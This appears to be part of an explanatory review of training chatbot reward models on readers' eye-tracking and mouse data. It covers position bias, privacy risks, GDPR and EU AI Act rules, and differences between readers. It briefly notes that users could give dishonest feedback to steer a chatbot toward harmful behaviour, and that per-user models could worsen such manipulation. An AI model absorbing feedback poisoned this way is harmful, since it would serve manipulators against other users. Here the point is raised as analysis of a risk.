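Using attention data only to help decide whether to trust a label is relatively safe, because the policy gets no reward for holding anyone's attention. A fixed minimum for attention can still wrongly exclude people who read quickly or whose webcams work badly.

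Behaviour may also represent users better than trained annotators' ratings do. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Behaviour also covers most users, who don't volunteer ratings, because everyone who reads a response leaves some trace of how they read it.

Measuring behaviour can also make it harder to give strategic feedback. Williams and colleagues note that some users may rate responses dishonestly to steer a chatbot towards harmful behaviour. A natural sequence of fixations would be difficult to fake because readers make about four a second. Total times work best with webcams, but they are much easier to fake because a user can keep looking at one response, and a program can move the mouse.

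But eye-tracking data do contain human biases, despite the claim in *Seeing Eye to AI*, because a response's position on the screen affects how people read it. Developers can correct the average effect by showing each pair in both orders. If the right-hand position adds s milliseconds to the reading time, the difference between A and B, averaged over the two orders, is

$$\frac{(t_A - t_B + s) + (t_A - t_B - s)}{2} = t_A - t_B.$$

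The position effect cancels if it is the same for both responses, but it remains in each individual record.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that gaze predictors inevitably reflect biases in their training data. GazeReward also learns from human preference labels, so it can learn the biases in those labels even if the gaze data have none. It is more plausible that eye movements avoid some biases that arise when people answer questions, such as a habit of giving everything four out of five. But people may read more carefully when they know a camera is tracking their eyes.

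### What a reading record can reveal

A user decides whether to give a heart, but has much less control over what their eye movements reveal. If someone asks a chatbot about a headache, the conversation already contains sensitive information, and a gaze record might also show that they reread the sentence about brain tumours.

Reading patterns can reveal things about a reader that the text does not. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading*, as its title suggests, uses eye movements to estimate how well someone knows a language. People with dyslexia typically make more and longer fixations, so a record of someone's reading may hint at the condition, although tiredness or an unfamiliar language can have similar effects. Eye movements also differ between people consistently enough to help identify them.

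The risk depends on the equipment. A laboratory tracker that takes 2,000 samples a second can record the speed and shape of each saccade. IFLLM took about ten samples a second, so most saccades fell between two samples. Such data are less suitable for identifying someone by fine eye movements, but they still show reading speed, rereading and how far the person read.

Chang and colleagues collected IFLLM with approval from an ethics board. They asked participants for consent and did not record video. They anonymised the workers' identifiers before releasing the data, which makes the workers harder to identify, but their reading habits remain in the recordings. Since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, the dataset contains many recordings of the same people.

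OASST-ETC is also public. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues released its raw gaze positions, filtered fixations, reading times and skin conductance data. Raw data let other researchers check choices such as the correction for drift, but they contain more personal detail than the averages that most training methods need.

People may not notice when a website records their mouse movements. Browsers ask for permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it records mouse movements on its own pages. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings might encourage more companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

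Synthetic gaze avoids most of the privacy problems of recording readers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues state that GazeReward raises no privacy concerns because it uses only synthetic gaze. This is true for the people whose preferences the reward model learns, since gaze predicted from text contains nothing about how any of them read it. However, building the gaze predictors still required recordings of people reading. Synthetic gaze also lacks the information that recorded gaze can add about an individual's judgement, because that information comes from the same dependence on the reader that makes recorded gaze personal.

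### European rules on biometric data and emotion recognition

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gaze or mouse data are personal data if they relate to someone a developer can identify. The developer then needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process them. Data stored under a code instead of a name are still personal data if someone can link the code to the person.

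The GDPR has stricter rules for health data and for biometric data used to identify someone. These rules would not normally apply to reading times used only to train a reward model. They probably would apply if the developer used the same data to recognise returning users or infer dyslexia, and the developer would then need an exception such as explicit consent.

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that the data identify anyone. The definition covers data from the technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, which plausibly includes eye movements and may include mouse movements. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, and its introductory text lists satisfaction among the emotions.

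A program that uses eye movements to infer whether a reader is satisfied with a response would therefore probably count as emotion recognition. It is less clear whether a program that only predicts which of two responses someone prefers would count, because a preference is not obviously an emotion or an intention.

The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that tracked its annotators' eyes to infer their satisfaction could fall under this ban. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it.

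The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but this exemption would not cover a company's commercial chatbot. Running a gaze predictor on text should fall outside the emotion recognition rules, because it does not use any reader's biometric data.

### Whose reading the model learns

A gaze-based reward model learns from a narrow group of readers. GazeReward's two predictors were trained only on English texts, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues removed all conversations in other languages. They acknowledge that the method may work less well in those languages.

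Moving to another writing system requires changes at several stages. Hebrew and Arabic readers move mainly from right to left, so go-past time has to end when the eyes move to the left of a word. The rule for correcting drift in OASST-ETC would also need reversing. The redistribution method of Lee and colleagues may need less adjustment, because it uses the order of tokens rather than their positions on the screen. Chinese has no spaces between words, so researchers have to decide where each word begins and ends before calculating its reading time.

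Differences in knowledge can be just as important within one language. Suppose a physicist and a beginner read an answer that correctly mentions "scattering" but also claims that the sky gets its colour from the sea. Their reading times, in milliseconds, might be:

| Reader | "scattering" | "sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 220 | 500 |
| Beginner | 480 | 240 |
| Average | 350 | 370 |

If a physicist pauses at a false claim and a beginner pauses at an unfamiliar term, averaging their responses obscures both reactions. Most of the data in IFLLM probably comes from readers like the beginner, because most workers were unfamiliar with its topics. A model trained on such data could learn which terms are hard for beginners, but the data would contain few examples of someone recognising an error.

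Reading speed can distort the data too. Suppose one person spends 18 seconds on the left response and 26 on the right, while a reader with dyslexia spends 36 and 52. The difference is 8 seconds for the first person and 16 for the second, so the second may appear to have a stronger preference, but the ratio is 0.69 for both. IFLLM includes both differences and ratios as features. Using ratios alone would remove this effect of overall speed, but it would not correct for every difference between readers, because people with dyslexia may slow down much more on some words than on others.

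Personalised models could account for more of these differences, and Chang and colleagues hope that implicit feedback will make such models practical at scale. Developers would then have to store reading records linked to individuals. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make targeted manipulation worse.
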